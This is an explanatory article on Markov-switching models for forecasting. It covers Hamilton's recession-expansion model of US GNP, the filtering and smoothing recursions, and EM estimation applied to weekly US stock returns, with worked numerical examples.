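# Markov-switching models for forecasting time series: Hamilton's model, its extensions, and where they fail

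## Time series whose mean and variance change

A Markov-switching model describes a time series (a sequence of measurements in order of date) whose behaviour changes from one phase to another. Economic output, for example, grows in most quarters and shrinks in some, and share prices may move little for years and then swing violently for a few months. The model represents each phase as a regime, a state with its own values of some of the parameters, such as the average or the variance. A random process called a Markov chain determines which regime holds in each period. Forecasters can't observe the regime directly, so they have to infer it from the series. *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series* (Hamilton, 1989) gave the method its best-known form and applied it to the output of the United States.

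Regimes earn their place in a forecasting model only if they improve on a model without them, so the simpler model comes first.

### Forecasting with fixed parameters

A linear autoregression, or AR, forecasts a series by a fixed weighted sum of its own past values. With one past value it reads

yₜ = c + φyₜ₋₁ + εₜ

where yₜ is the value at date t, c and φ are fixed numbers, and εₜ is a shock with mean zero that past data cannot predict. Suppose y is output growth in per cent a year, c is 1.5 and φ is 0.5. If growth last quarter was 5%, the forecast for this quarter is 1.5 + 0.5 × 5 = 4%. Feeding that forecast back into the equation gives 3.5% for the next quarter and 3.25% for the one after, and the sequence closes in on the long-run mean, c/(1 − φ) = 3%.

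If growth then turns out to be 2.5%, the forecast error is 2.5 − 4 = −1.5 points. *Fundamental Concepts of Time-Series Econometrics*, a chapter of teaching notes from Reed College, explains that even the best possible forecast from past data misses by the shock εₜ. Forecasters therefore compare models by the typical size of their errors, usually measured by the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared error. Errors of −1.5, 0.5 and 1 give an RMSE of about 1.08. Squaring gives large errors disproportionate weight.

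A series is stationary if its mean, its variance and the correlation between values a given distance apart are the same at every date. The autoregression above is stationary whenever φ lies between −1 and 1, because the effect of each shock then fades. At φ = 1 the effect never fades, so the series has no mean to return to.

### The Markov chain

US economic growth seems to vary around different averages in expansions and recessions, rather than around a steady 3%. *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts* (Hamilton, 2016), a survey of the field, divides the quarters from 1947 to 2004 into expansions and recessions using the standard list kept by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation. Growth averaged 4.5% a year in expansions and −1.2% in recessions, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points around those averages. Expansions continued into the next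 quarter 95% of the time, and recessions 78% of the time.

Those two percentages define a Markov chain, a random sequence of states in which the next state depends only on the present one. The transition probability pᵢⱼ is the chance that regime j follows regime i. With expansion as regime 1 and recession as regime 2, the transition matrix is:

| | Expansion next quarter | Recession next quarter |
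|---|---|---|
| **Expansion now** | p₁₁ = 0.95 | p₁₂ = 0.05 |
| **Recession now** | p₂₁ = 0.22 | p₂₂ = 0.78 |

Each row sums to one. (Some authors, Hamilton's survey among them, print the matrix with rows and columns exchanged.)

How long does a regime last? Once begun, it lasts at least one quarter for certain, at least two with probability pᵢᵢ, at least three with probability pᵢᵢ², and so on. The sum of these probabilities is the expected duration:

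1 + pᵢᵢ + pᵢᵢ² + … = 1/(1 − pᵢᵢ)

The formula gives an expected duration of 1/0.05 = 20 quarters for expansions and 1/0.22, or about four and a half quarters, for recessions. It assumes that a regime's chance of ending doesn't depend on how long it has lasted. But *Measuring Business Cycles* (Diebold and Rudebusch, 1994) reports evidence that postwar US contractions became more likely to end the longer they had lasted.

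The long-run share of time in each regime follows from a balance of traffic. Over a long stretch, moves from expansion to recession must equal moves the other way. If π₁ and π₂ are the two shares, then π₁p₁₂ = π₂p₂₁, and since the shares sum to one,

π₁ = p₂₁/(p₁₂ + p₂₁) = 0.22/0.27 ≈ 0.81

The economy spends about 81% of its quarters in expansion and 19% in recession.

The most useful number for forecasting that can be computed from the matrix is the regime persistence, ρ = p₁₁ + p₂₂ − 1, which is 0.73 here. With each quarter further ahead, the gap between a regime's forecast probability and its long-run probability shrinks by this factor. An economy in recession now has a 78% chance of being in recession next quarter, 42% in a year and 25% in two years, close to the long-run probability of 19%. If ρ were zero, the two rows of the matrix would be identical, and knowing the current regime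 would not help predict the next quarter's.

### What a single set of parameters misses

If the economy really has these two regimes, a forecaster who fits a single mean to it will get the overall average, 0.81 × 4.5 + 0.19 × (−1.2), or about 3.4%. That is about one percentage point too low in expansions and more than four and a half points too high in recessions.

An autoregression does better, because a weak quarter lowers its next forecast. But it cannot adapt enough. Timmermann (1999), in *Moments of Markov Switching Models*, derived the variance and the correlations that regimes produce. For two regimes with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the overall variance is

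π₁σ₁² + π₂σ₂² + π₁π₂(μ₁ − μ₂)²

and the covariance between neighbouring values is the last of these terms multiplied by ρ. With the US figures the correlation between one quarter's growth and the next comes to 0.21, which is the φ that a one-lag autoregression would settle on. After a quarter at −1.2% its forecast is 2.5%. Someone who knew that the quarter belonged to a recession would forecast 0.22 × 4.5 + 0.78 × (−1.2), or roughly zero. At the other end, after a freak quarter of 12% growth the autoregression predicts 5.2%, although even certain knowledge of an expansion would justify only 4.2%.

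Adding more lags does not fix this. The best forecast is an average of 4.2% and roughly zero, weighted by the probability that the economy was in each regime last quarter. Hamilton notes in his survey that a probability cannot go below zero or above one, so the weights, and therefore the forecast, must be a nonlinear function of past growth, which a sum of past growth rates with fixed weights cannot reproduce.

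On the same figures, a forecaster who always knew last quarter's regime would have an RMSE of 3.81 points, only 6% below the autoregression's 4.05. Most of the error comes from ordinary variation within regimes, which knowing the regime cannot remove. The gain is concentrated in quarters that follow a recession quarter, where it matters most and RMSE falls from 4.9 to 4.2. A real forecaster, who has to guess the regime, would gain less.

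Ignoring regimes can also make shocks seem to last longer than they do. Timmermann considered a series with two regimes, a 99% chance each period of staying in the current one, and, within each regime, a standard deviation of 1 and no correlation over time. When the regime means differed by 1, 2 and 3, the correlation between neighbouring values across the whole series was about 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. An analyst who fitted one set of parameters would conclude that shocks fade slowly, when in fact they vanish at once and the mean occasionally jumps.

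When variance changes between regimes, a model with a single variance gives forecast intervals that are too wide in calm periods and too narrow in turbulent ones. Timmermann fitted two regimes to monthly stock returns in four countries and found that volatility in the turbulent regime was around three times that in the calm one for Britain and the United States. Suppose returns have mean zero in both regimes, with standard deviations of 4% and 12%, and that the calm regime persists with probability 0.97 and the turbulent one with probability 0.75. Then 11% of months are turbulent, and the overall standard deviation is about 5.5%. A normal distribution with that standard deviation would put 95% of returns within 10.7 percentage points of zero. Fewer than 1% of returns fall outside that band in calm months, compared with 37% in turbulent months. Across all months the share is about 5%, so checking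 only the band's average coverage would not reveal the problem.

The error here is in the density forecast, the full probability distribution for the future value. The point forecast, a single predicted number, is zero in either regime, so it is unaffected. Whether modeling regimes helps can therefore depend on the kind of forecast needed.

### Hidden regimes, dated breaks and thresholds

The calculations above assumed that the forecaster knows the current regime, but regimes can't be observed directly, and a single observation may not be enough to identify one. Suppose a forecaster knows every parameter of the US example but has seen only one quarter, with growth of exactly −1.2%, the recession average. That growth rate is 3.8 times as likely in a recession quarter as in an expansion quarter, but expansion quarters are 4.4 times as common, so the probability of expansion is still 54%. To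 identify the regime, the forecaster needs a run of observations, combined with the transition probabilities.

Economists had worked on regimes for decades before Hamilton. In the older form, switching regression, one equation relates an outcome to explanatory variables in some periods and another equation does so in the rest. Goldfeld and Quandt (1973), in *The Estimation of Structural Shifts by Switching Regressions*, surveyed the ways to model which equation applies in each period.

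In the simplest case, one equation holds up to some date and the other afterwards. If the date is known, the analyst splits the sample and estimates each part separately. If not, the analyst tries every possible date and keeps the one that fits best. Either way, the model describes the past but cannot forecast the next change. In his survey, Hamilton calls this a practical drawback and notes that the approach also wastes information when phases such as recessions recur.

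In a threshold model, an observed variable determines which regime holds. Goldfeld and Quandt cite a wage equation by the economist Daniel Hamermesh with one set of coefficients for consumer-price inflation below 2% and another for inflation above it. In the time-series version, which the statistician Howell Tong developed, that variable is a past value of the series itself. Once the analyst has estimated the threshold, the regime is known from which side of it the variable falls on. When regimes are hidden, a quarter of negative growth is only evidence of recession, and the analyst infers the regime from the whole history of the series. The threshold model is easier to use, provided the analyst has found the right variable and the right threshold.

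The regime can also be chosen at random. The early version drew it independently for each observation, with the same probabilities every time, which amounts to a ρ of zero. Goldfeld and Quandt replaced the independent draws with a Markov chain, defined by a transition matrix, in *A Markov model for switching regressions* (1973), sixteen years before Hamilton's paper. In their formula, the probability of a regime at a given observation depends only on the starting probabilities and the number of steps the chain has taken, not on the data observed up to then. Hamilton put the chain inside an autoregression and supplied an algorithm that updates the regime probabilities with each new observation, which makes the model usable for forecasting.

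### Two senses of "nonstationary"

The word "nonstationary" in Hamilton's title refers to the level of output, which drifts upward and has no fixed mean to return to. In his model, the growth rate of output switches between regimes.

The growth rate in such a model is usually stationary. In the two-regime example, the expected growth for any quarter far in the future is 3.4%, with a standard deviation of 4.1 points. The forecast for the next quarter changes as evidence about the regime comes in, but the two means, the variance and the transition matrix are constant.

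When the autoregressive coefficients also switch, stationarity within each regime is neither necessary nor sufficient for stationarity of the whole process, as Francq and Zakoïan (2001) proved in *Stationarity of Multivariate Markov-Switching ARMA Models*. A regime with φ = 1.1 would make the series explode if it lasted forever, but the series can still be stationary if that regime is rare and φ is 0.5 the rest of the time. Conversely, with several variables or several lags, alternating between two stable equations can produce growing swings.

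In the standard model, regimes recur. Timmermann shows that a structural break, which is permanent, is the special case in which the transition matrix gives zero probability of returning to an earlier regime, and warns that if this probability is very small instead, no sample of realistic length will distinguish a break from a rare regime. The distinction still matters for forecasting, because the old conditions eventually return only if the regime is rare.

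According to Hamilton's survey, a common finding is that the variance of US output growth fell permanently in 1984, while mean growth has continued to turn negative in recessions. A model of the whole postwar period then needs four regimes, expansion and recession before 1984 and expansion and recession after it, with no probability of returning from the later two to the earlier two. This model still covers only changes already in the data, because its estimated transition matrix has no row for a regime that has never occurred.

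## US output, 1951 to 1984: Hamilton's model of recession and expansion

Linear models imply that a recession is just several unfavourable shocks in a row, in an economy that works the same way throughout, as Hamilton points out in his survey. Another view is that different forces take over in a downturn, for instance when demand falls in many industries at once and the newly unemployed cut their own spending. Hamilton's 1989 model put this second view into a form that economists could estimate from a single series, the growth rate of US output.

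### A mean that switches

The series is real gross national product (GNP), the inflation-adjusted output of a country's residents and firms, wherever they produce it. Growth, yₜ, is 100 times the change in the logarithm of GNP, which is close to the percentage change on the previous quarter. These are quarterly rates, so 1% here corresponds to about 4% a year. The model is an autoregression with four lags, an AR(4), around a mean that depends on the regime:

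yₜ = μ(sₜ) + φ₁[yₜ₋₁ − μ(sₜ₋₁)] + … + φ₄[yₜ₋₄ − μ(sₜ₋₄)] + εₜ

Here sₜ is the regime in quarter t, and μ(sₜ) equals μ₁ in an expansion and μ₂ in a recession. Each bracket is the difference between growth in an earlier quarter and the mean for that quarter's regime. The shock εₜ has a normal distribution with variance σ². The variance and the four coefficients are the same in both regimes. The model has nine parameters, including the two transition probabilities.

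The regimes follow a Markov chain that is independent of the shocks. A very bad quarter therefore cannot cause a recession in the model, though it may be evidence that one has already begun.

Hamilton let the mean switch, but he could have let the constant term of the autoregression switch instead. Krolzig (2000), in *Predicting Markov-Switching Vector Autoregressive Processes*, explains that expected growth moves to its new average over several quarters when the constant switches, but jumps there at once when the mean does. A switching mean makes the model harder to estimate, because the equation then contains past regimes as well as the present one.

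### The Hamilton filter

Without the autoregressive terms, growth is the regime's mean plus a shock, which makes it easier to see how the regime can be inferred. The Hamilton filter infers it by going through the series one quarter at a time and computing the filtered probability of each regime, which is the probability given the data up to that quarter.

Suppose last quarter's filtered probability of recession was 10%, and growth this quarter is −0.5%. The best-fitting parameters for the US data, rounded, are mean growth of 1.16% in expansions and −0.36% in recessions, a variance of 0.59, a 0.755 chance that a recession continues into the next quarter, and a 0.096 chance that an expansion is followed by a recession.

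The filter begins by predicting the regime before looking at the new figure. With Yₜ₋₁ standing for all growth figures up to last quarter, the predicted probability of regime j is

P(sₜ = j | Yₜ₋₁) = p₁ⱼ P(sₜ₋₁ = 1 | Yₜ₋₁) + p₂ⱼ P(sₜ₋₁ = 2 | Yₜ₋₁)

For recession this gives 0.9 × 0.096 + 0.1 × 0.755, or about 16%.

Next, the filter weighs each regime by how well it accounts for the new figure. The measure is the height of the regime's normal curve at the observed growth rate:

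f(yₜ | sₜ = j) = exp[−(yₜ − μⱼ)²/2σ²] / √(2πσ²)

Growth of −0.5% is 0.14 points below the recession mean and 1.66 points below the expansion mean. At that value, the density curves have heights of 0.510 for recession and 0.050 for expansion, so growth of −0.5% is about ten times as likely in a recession. Multiplying each height by the predicted probability of its regime gives 0.0825 for recession and 0.0419 for expansion.

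These two products don't add up to one, so the last step is to divide each by their sum, 0.1244. This is Bayes's rule:

P(sₜ = j | Yₜ) = P(sₜ = j | Yₜ₋₁) f(yₜ | sₜ = j) / f(yₜ | Yₜ₋₁)

After one bad quarter, the updated probability of recession is 0.0825/0.1244, or about 66%, up from 16%. That leaves about a one-in-three chance that the expansion continues.

The forecast for next quarter uses the prediction step again. The chance of recession next quarter is 0.66 × 0.755 + 0.34 × 0.096, or about 53%. The growth forecast is the average of the two means, weighted by the chances of recession and expansion, which is 0.53 × (−0.36) + 0.47 × 1.16, or about 0.35%. When that quarter's growth figure arrives, the calculation repeats with 66% in place of 10%.

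The filter needs a starting probability for each regime. The usual choice is the long-run share of time spent in that regime, which with these parameters gives a 28% probability of recession. In his survey, Hamilton lists other options, such as giving each regime equal probability or estimating the starting probabilities along with the other parameters.

### Why four lags involve five regimes

With the autoregressive terms restored, the probability of a given growth figure depends on past regimes as well as the current one. For example, the coefficient on the fourth lag is about −0.21. Suppose growth a year ago was 0.5%. If the economy was then in expansion, growth was 0.66 points below its mean, and the fourth lag adds 0.14 points to expected growth now. If the economy was in recession, the same 0.5% was 0.86 points above its mean, and the fourth lag subtracts 0.18 points. The effects of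 the other three lags also depend on the regimes in their quarters, so expected growth depends on the current regime and those of the previous four quarters.

Hamilton solves this by redefining the state as the ordered sequence of regimes in the current quarter and the previous four. Each quarter has two possible regimes, so there are 2⁵ = 32 states, and each state determines every mean in the equation.

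The enlarged state still follows a Markov chain. Hamilton's survey shows this for a single lag, where there are four states. From "recession now, expansion before", the economy can move to only two of them. The recession either continues, with probability p₂₂, giving "recession now, recession before", or ends, with probability p₂₁, giving "expansion now, recession before". The other two states cannot come next, because this quarter's regime has to appear as next quarter's "before". In the 32-state chain, each state likewise has two possible successors, reached with the original transition probabilities.

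The filter then runs as before, with 32 probabilities instead of two. The filtered probability of recession is the sum of the probabilities of the 16 states in which the current quarter is in recession.

### Estimating the parameters

The sum that the filter divides by, 0.1244 in the example, has a second use. It is the predictive density of the new observation, f(yₜ | Yₜ₋₁), and it measures how well the model anticipated the figure that actually came. Growth of 1% in the same quarter would have scored 0.44. Adding the logarithms of these densities over the whole sample gives the log likelihood:

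L = Σ log f(yₜ | Yₜ₋₁)

Maximum likelihood estimation searches for the parameter values that maximize L. These values make the observed growth rates, each forecast one quarter ahead, least surprising over the whole sample.

The likelihood is a sum over every sequence of regimes that could have produced the data, as Boldin (1996) explains in *A Check on the Robustness of Hamilton's Markov Switching Model Approach*. For 131 quarters there are 2¹³¹ such sequences, a number with 40 digits, so the sum looks impossible to compute directly. The filter avoids listing the sequences by merging, at each date, all histories that share the same last five regimes. The calculation then needs 32 densities a quarter, or about 4,200 in all.

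The 131 quarters run from the second quarter of 1952 to the end of 1984. The first five quarters of the data drop out because computing growth uses up one and the lags use up four, according to the documentation for RATS, Estima's econometrics program.

### The estimates

Several people have repeated Hamilton's estimation on his data and obtained almost exactly his results. The figures below come from *Markov switching autoregression models*, a worked example for the Python statistics library statsmodels. The standard error indicates how much an estimate is likely to differ from the true value by chance.

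| Parameter | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Mean growth in expansion, % a quarter | 1.16 | 0.07 |
| Mean growth in recession, % a quarter | −0.36 | 0.26 |
| Variance of the shock | 0.59 | 0.10 |
| φ₁ | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| φ₂ | −0.06 | 0.14 |
| φ₃ | −0.25 | 0.11 |
| φ₄ | −0.21 | 0.11 |
| Probability, recession to recession | 0.755 | 0.097 |
| Probability, expansion to recession | 0.096 | 0.038 |

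The 1.522 in Hamilton's 1989 paper is the difference between the expansion and recession means, not the expansion mean itself. Adding it to the recession mean of −0.358 gives the expansion mean of about 1.16. Ahking (2013), in *Measuring U.S. Business Cycles*, lists 1.522 beside a replicated expansion mean of 1.164 as the one estimate that differs, but the two results agree because −0.358 + 1.522 = 1.164.

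Converted to annual rates, output grew by about 4.7% in expansions and shrank by 1.4% in recessions. The estimation did not require the lower mean to be negative, and the two regimes could have turned out to be fast and slow growth, or something unrelated to the business cycle. The evidence that the two means differ is much stronger than the evidence that the lower one is negative. The 95% confidence interval for the recession mean runs from −0.88% to 0.16% per quarter, so the data do not rule out recessions in which output merely stagnates.

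The coefficients on the first two lags are close to zero, so within an expansion, an unusually good quarter barely helps to predict the next one. An ordinary autoregression fitted to GNP growth, by contrast, finds a clear positive effect of last quarter's growth on this quarter's. Boldin attributes the difference to the transition probabilities, which account for most of the short-term persistence. By Timmermann's formula, these means and transition probabilities produce a correlation of about 0.29 between one quarter's growth and the next, even without the autoregressive terms.

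The transition probabilities imply that a recession lasts about 4.1 quarters on average and an expansion about 10.4. Both estimates are rough because the sample contains only seven recessions. The confidence interval for the probability that a recession continues into the next quarter runs from 0.565 to 0.944, which implies an average length of anywhere from a little over two quarters to about eighteen.

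The point estimates are also fragile. Boldin found that, on a revised version of the GNP data, the likelihood has several peaks and these estimates correspond to one that is not the highest.

### Recession dates

The estimation used no information about when recessions had occurred, so the official dates are a useful check. Hamilton dated the recessions using smoothed probabilities, which draw on the whole sample, including later data. He counted a quarter as part of a recession if its smoothed probability of recession was above 50%.

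Later data can considerably change the estimated probability that a quarter was in recession. In the worked example, the filtered probability was 66%. If growth in the following quarter is −0.5% again, the probability that the recession had already begun in that earlier quarter rises to 89%. If growth rebounds to 1.5%, the probability falls to 39%, and the earlier quarter was more likely a weak one within an expansion.

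The table compares the official peaks and troughs of the NBER with Hamilton's dates, which Ahking reprints.

| NBER peak | NBER trough | Hamilton peak | Hamilton trough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1953 Q2 | 1954 Q2 | 1953 Q3 | 1954 Q2 |
| 1957 Q3 | 1958 Q2 | 1957 Q1 | 1958 Q1 |
| 1960 Q2 | 1961 Q1 | 1960 Q2 | 1960 Q4 |
| 1969 Q4 | 1970 Q4 | 1969 Q3 | 1970 Q4 |
| 1973 Q4 | 1975 Q1 | 1974 Q1 | 1975 Q1 |
| 1980 Q1 | 1980 Q3 | 1979 Q2 | 1980 Q3 |
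| 1981 Q3 | 1982 Q4 | 1981 Q2 | 1982 Q4 |

The model finds all seven recessions and no others, and it dates twelve of the fourteen turning points within one quarter of the official date. It puts the 1957 peak two quarters early and the 1980 peak three quarters early. Ahking calculates that Hamilton's chronology and the official one agree on the phase of the economy 92% of the time. However, expansions are so common that two unrelated chronologies with the same proportions of expansion and recession would agree 68% of the time.

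The agreement is still remarkable, because Hamilton used only total output, while the NBER's committee also looks at income, employment, sales and industrial production. But he dated the recessions with hindsight, using later data and parameters estimated from them, which a forecaster in 1979 did not have.

Expansions in Hamilton's chronology last 14.7 quarters on average, but the model's own transition probabilities imply an average of 10.4. The 50% rule may explain part of the gap, since it doesn't count a spell as a recession if the probability of recession rises but stays below one half. Chance could explain the rest, because the sample contains so few expansions.

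### A permanent loss of output

Hamilton concluded from his estimates that a typical recession goes with a permanent drop of 3% in the level of GNP.

A short calculation, again without the autoregressive terms, comes close to this figure. Imagine two economies with the same output today, one in expansion and one in recession. Expected growth next quarter differs between them by the gap in means times the regime persistence ρ, which here is 0.904 + 0.755 − 1 = 0.66. That is 1.52 × 0.66, or 1.0 percentage point. The difference shrinks by the factor ρ in each further quarter, so the differences add up to

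1.0 + 0.66 + 0.43 + … = 1.0/(1 − 0.66) ≈ 2.9%

The economy that starts in recession never makes up this shortfall. After the trough, growth averages 1.16%, the normal rate for an expansion, so output stays about 3% below its old path.

The size of the loss is estimated, but its permanence is built into the model, which has only two growth rates and so cannot include a phase of rapid recovery. When Krolzig fitted three regimes to US output and employment growth together, the third was a phase of high growth that followed recessions until 1985. If such recoveries are real, some of the lost output came back, and the two-regime model overstates the permanent loss.

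### Forecasting several quarters ahead

The forecasting method extends easily to longer horizons. Let μ̄ be the long-run average growth rate, which is 0.72 × 1.16 + 0.28 × (−0.36), or 0.74% a quarter. Let mₜ be the average of the two regime means, weighted by this quarter's filtered probabilities. Without autoregressive terms, the forecast for k quarters ahead is

ŷₜ₊ₖ = μ̄ + ρᵏ(mₜ − μ̄)

In the worked example, mₜ is 0.66 × (−0.36) + 0.34 × 1.16, or about 0.15%, which is 0.58 points below average. One quarter ahead, the shortfall shrinks to 0.38 points, which gives the forecast of 0.35% found earlier. The forecast then rises quickly towards the average, reaching 0.48% for two quarters ahead, 0.63% for a year ahead and 0.71% for two years ahead.

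Krolzig derived the corresponding formula with the autoregressive terms kept. For a model with one lag, it amounts to

ŷₜ₊ₖ = μ̄ + ρᵏ(mₜ − μ̄) + φᵏ(yₜ − mₜ)

The formula splits the latest departure from average growth into a part due to the regime, which fades at the rate ρ, and a part due to ordinary shocks, which fades at the rate φ. Separating the two parts is useful only if the rates differ. When ρ equals φ, the terms in mₜ cancel, leaving the forecast of an ordinary autoregression, μ̄ + φᵏ(yₜ − μ̄). A series can therefore have distinct, persistent regimes that don't improve its point forecasts. Separating the two parts looks useful for US output, because ρ is 0.66 and the first autoregressive coefficient is close to zero.

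The uncertainty around the forecast also depends on the regime probabilities, even though the shocks have the same variance in both regimes. If the forecaster is sure that the economy is in expansion, the standard deviation of next quarter's growth is 0.89 points, compared with 1.08 points in the worked example. In that example, doubt about the current regime and the chance of a switch before next quarter together account for almost half of the variance, and the ordinary shock accounts for the rest. The density forecast is a mixture of two normal curves, one centred on each regime's mean.

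### Why the forecast is nonlinear

If the regimes are known, the model is linear, because growth is a fixed weighted sum of past growth rates plus a constant that depends on the regimes. Hamilton shows in his survey that the mean behaves like a first-order autoregression with coefficient ρ. The forecast is also linear in the filtered probabilities. The nonlinearity comes from the filter, which calculates these probabilities from the growth figures.

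With the two normal curves of the worked example, Bayes's rule reduces to a short formula:

odds of recession = predicted odds × exp(1.04 − 2.57yₜ)

Growth appears in an exponent, so each extra percentage point divides the odds of recession by about 13. The effect on the probability depends on the starting odds. The probability falls from 93% to 50% if the odds start at 13 to 1, but by less than one percentage point if they start at 1 to 100.

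The next table starts, like the example, from a 10% probability of recession last quarter and varies this quarter's growth.

| Growth this quarter | Updated probability of recession | Growth forecast for next quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.3% | 1.01% |
| 1% | 4% | 0.98% |
| 0% | 35% | 0.66% |
| −1% | 88% | 0.14% |
| −2% | 99% | 0.03% |

A fall in growth from 2% to 1% lowers the forecast by only 0.04 points, because both figures fit an expansion. A fall from 0% to −1% lowers it by more than half a point, because growth of −1% clearly indicates a recession. Even lower growth barely reduces the forecast further, because the forecast always lies between 0.01%, when recession is certain, and 1.02%, when expansion is certain.

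The best forecast with fixed weights has no such limits. Hamilton's survey notes that a series made up of a mean that follows an autoregression and an unpredictable shock belongs to the standard linear class ARMA(1,1), whose best linear forecast is well known. With these parameters, each extra percentage point of growth this quarter raises that forecast by 0.25 points, whether growth goes from −1% to 0% or from 1% to 2%. The linear forecast therefore reacts too much to good quarters in an established expansion and too little to figures near zero, where the regime is in doubt.

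The effect of a growth figure on the forecast also depends on the figures that came before it. Growth of 2% rather than 1% raises the forecast by 0.04 points if the probability of recession last quarter was 10%, but by 0.29 points if it was 90%, because the stronger figure is then evidence that the recession has ended. Krolzig nevertheless found the linear autoregression, which lacks this flexibility, slightly more accurate overall on data from after 1984.

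## Estimating the model by expectation-maximisation: rising and falling stock markets

Hamilton estimated the nine parameters of his output model by searching numerically for the highest likelihood. Such searches become slower and less reliable as the number of parameters grows. Hamilton's *Analysis of time series subject to changes in regime* (1990) describes an easier approach that uses an existing statistical method, expectation-maximisation (EM). It alternates between computing the probability of each regime at each date and re-estimating the parameters with those probabilities as weights.

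Stock returns make a simple example because one week's return hardly helps to predict the next, so the model needs no autoregressive terms. Kole (2010), in *Markov Switching Models*, uses 1,540 weekly returns on the MSCI index of US shares from January 1980 to July 2009. The returns are in per cent, net of the risk-free interest rate. In regime i, the return is normally distributed with mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ². Regime 1 is calm and regime 2 is turbulent.

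### If the regimes were visible

Suppose an analyst had a list showing which weeks were calm and which were turbulent. The best estimate of μ₁ would be the average return in the calm weeks, and the best estimate of p₁₂ would be the share of calm weeks that a turbulent week followed. These simple formulas work because the joint log likelihood of the returns and the regimes is a sum of separate pieces:

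Σ log f(yₜ | sₜ) + Σ log p(sₜ₋₁, sₜ) + log P(s₁)

Here p(sₜ₋₁, sₜ) is the probability of moving from state sₜ₋₁ to state sₜ in week t. The calm mean and variance appear only in the terms for calm weeks, and the transition probabilities appear only in the second sum, so the analyst can maximise each piece separately.

Because the regimes are hidden, the likelihood of the returns is a sum over all 2¹⁵⁴⁰ possible lists of regimes. The logarithm of this sum does not split into separate terms, so the best value of each parameter depends on all the others.

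EM starts from a guess at the parameters. The expectation step computes the probability of each regime in each week, and of each pair of regimes in successive weeks, given the whole sample. The maximisation step then applies the simple formulas, except that each week counts partly as calm and partly as turbulent. The two steps repeat with the new parameters until the likelihood stops rising.

### Smoothing backwards

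The expectation step needs smoothed probabilities, but the Hamilton filter produces only filtered ones. A second recursion, running backwards from the last week, turns them into smoothed probabilities.

Let Yₜ stand for the returns up to week t and Y for the whole sample. Returns after week t depend on that week's regime only through the regime of week t + 1. For someone who knew next week's regime, later returns would therefore add nothing about this week's, and Bayes's rule gives

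P(sₜ = i | sₜ₊₁ = j, Y) = P(sₜ = i | Yₜ) pᵢⱼ / P(sₜ₊₁ = j | Yₜ)

Multiplying by the smoothed probability of regime j next week gives the joint probability of the two successive regimes:

P(sₜ = i, sₜ₊₁ = j | Y) = P(sₜ = i | Yₜ) pᵢⱼ × P(sₜ₊₁ = j | Y) / P(sₜ₊₁ = j | Yₜ)

The last fraction is the smoothed probability of regime j next week divided by the filter's prediction of it. It exceeds one if later returns made that regime more likely. Adding the joint probabilities over both values of j gives the smoothed probability of regime i this week, and the recursion then moves back a week. In the last week of the sample, the filtered and smoothed probabilities are the same.

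### The update formulas

Write wᵢₜ for the smoothed probability of regime i in week t. The new transition probability is the expected number of moves from i to j, divided by the expected number of weeks in regime i that had a successor:

new pᵢⱼ = Σ P(sₜ = i, sₜ₊₁ = j | Y) / Σ wᵢₜ

Both sums leave out the last week. The new mean and variance are weighted averages over all weeks:

new μᵢ = Σ wᵢₜyₜ / Σ wᵢₜ

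new σᵢ² = Σ wᵢₜ(yₜ − new μᵢ)² / Σ wᵢₜ

If the model has an autoregressive term, so that yₜ = cᵢ + φᵢyₜ₋₁ + εₜ in regime i, the maximisation step chooses cᵢ and φᵢ to minimise

Σ wᵢₜ(yₜ − cᵢ − φᵢyₜ₋₁)²

This is weighted least squares, a regression in which some observations count more than others. Hamilton gives the same result in his survey for several variables and lags. The result applies when the constant switches, but in the 1989 output model the mean switches. There the means and the coefficients multiply each other, so one regression cannot estimate both.

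### One iteration on ten weeks

Kole starts the algorithm with means of 0.04 and −0.04, standard deviations of 1 and 4, an 80% chance of staying in the current regime, and a 50% chance of each regime in the first week. The table applies these values to the first ten returns, treated as the whole sample.

| Week | Return, % | Filtered probability of calm | Smoothed probability of calm |
|---|---|---|---|
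| 1 | −1.02 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 2.65 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 1.55 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 2.02 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| 6 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| 7 | 1.81 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| 8 | −2.47 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 9 | −4.24 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | −1.69 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

After week 7's return, the filter predicted a 61.7% chance that week 8 would be calm. The smoother also uses the later losses, which reduce that chance to 7.6%. The ratio of the smoothed probability to the predicted one is 0.124 for calm and 2.409 for turbulence. The filtered probability that week 7 was calm is 0.694, so the smoothed probability is 0.694 × (0.8 × 0.124 + 0.2 × 2.409), or about 40%.

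The smoothed probabilities of calm add up to 3.90, so the ten weeks count as 3.90 calm weeks and 6.10 turbulent ones. Weighting each return by these probabilities gives new means of 0.74 for calm and −0.54 for turbulence, with standard deviations of 1.29 and 2.41. Week 10 has no successor, so the transition probabilities use only the first nine weeks. These include 3.70 expected calm weeks, 2.45 of which were followed by another calm week, so the new p₁₁ is 2.45/3.70 = 0.66. For turbulence, the new p₂₂ is 4.37/5.30 = 0.82. The log likelihood of the ten returns rises from −24.4 to −21.1.

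### Calm and turbulent markets, 1980 to 2009

On the full sample, Kole's algorithm needed 48 steps.

| | Start | After 1 step | After 3 steps | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm mean, % a week | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Calm standard deviation | 1.00 | 1.14 | 1.26 | 1.56 |
| Turbulent mean, % a week | −0.04 | −0.13 | −0.23 | −0.30 |
| Turbulent standard deviation | 4.00 | 3.14 | 3.10 | 3.41 |
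| Probability, calm to calm | 0.800 | 0.822 | 0.853 | 0.977 |
| Probability, turbulent to turbulent | 0.800 | 0.790 | 0.820 | 0.948 |
| Log likelihood | −3423.6 | −3352.8 | −3337.7 | −3310.2 |

The calm regime is a rising market that lasts about 43 weeks on average. The turbulent regime is a falling market that lasts about 19 weeks on average and is more than twice as volatile. It covers the crash of October 1987, the Asian and Russian crises of 1997 and 1998, the aftermath of the technology bubble and the credit crisis of 2007 and 2008. The evidence for higher volatility is much stronger than that for falling prices. The turbulent regime's mean return has a standard error of 0.17, and its 95% confidence interval just includes zero.

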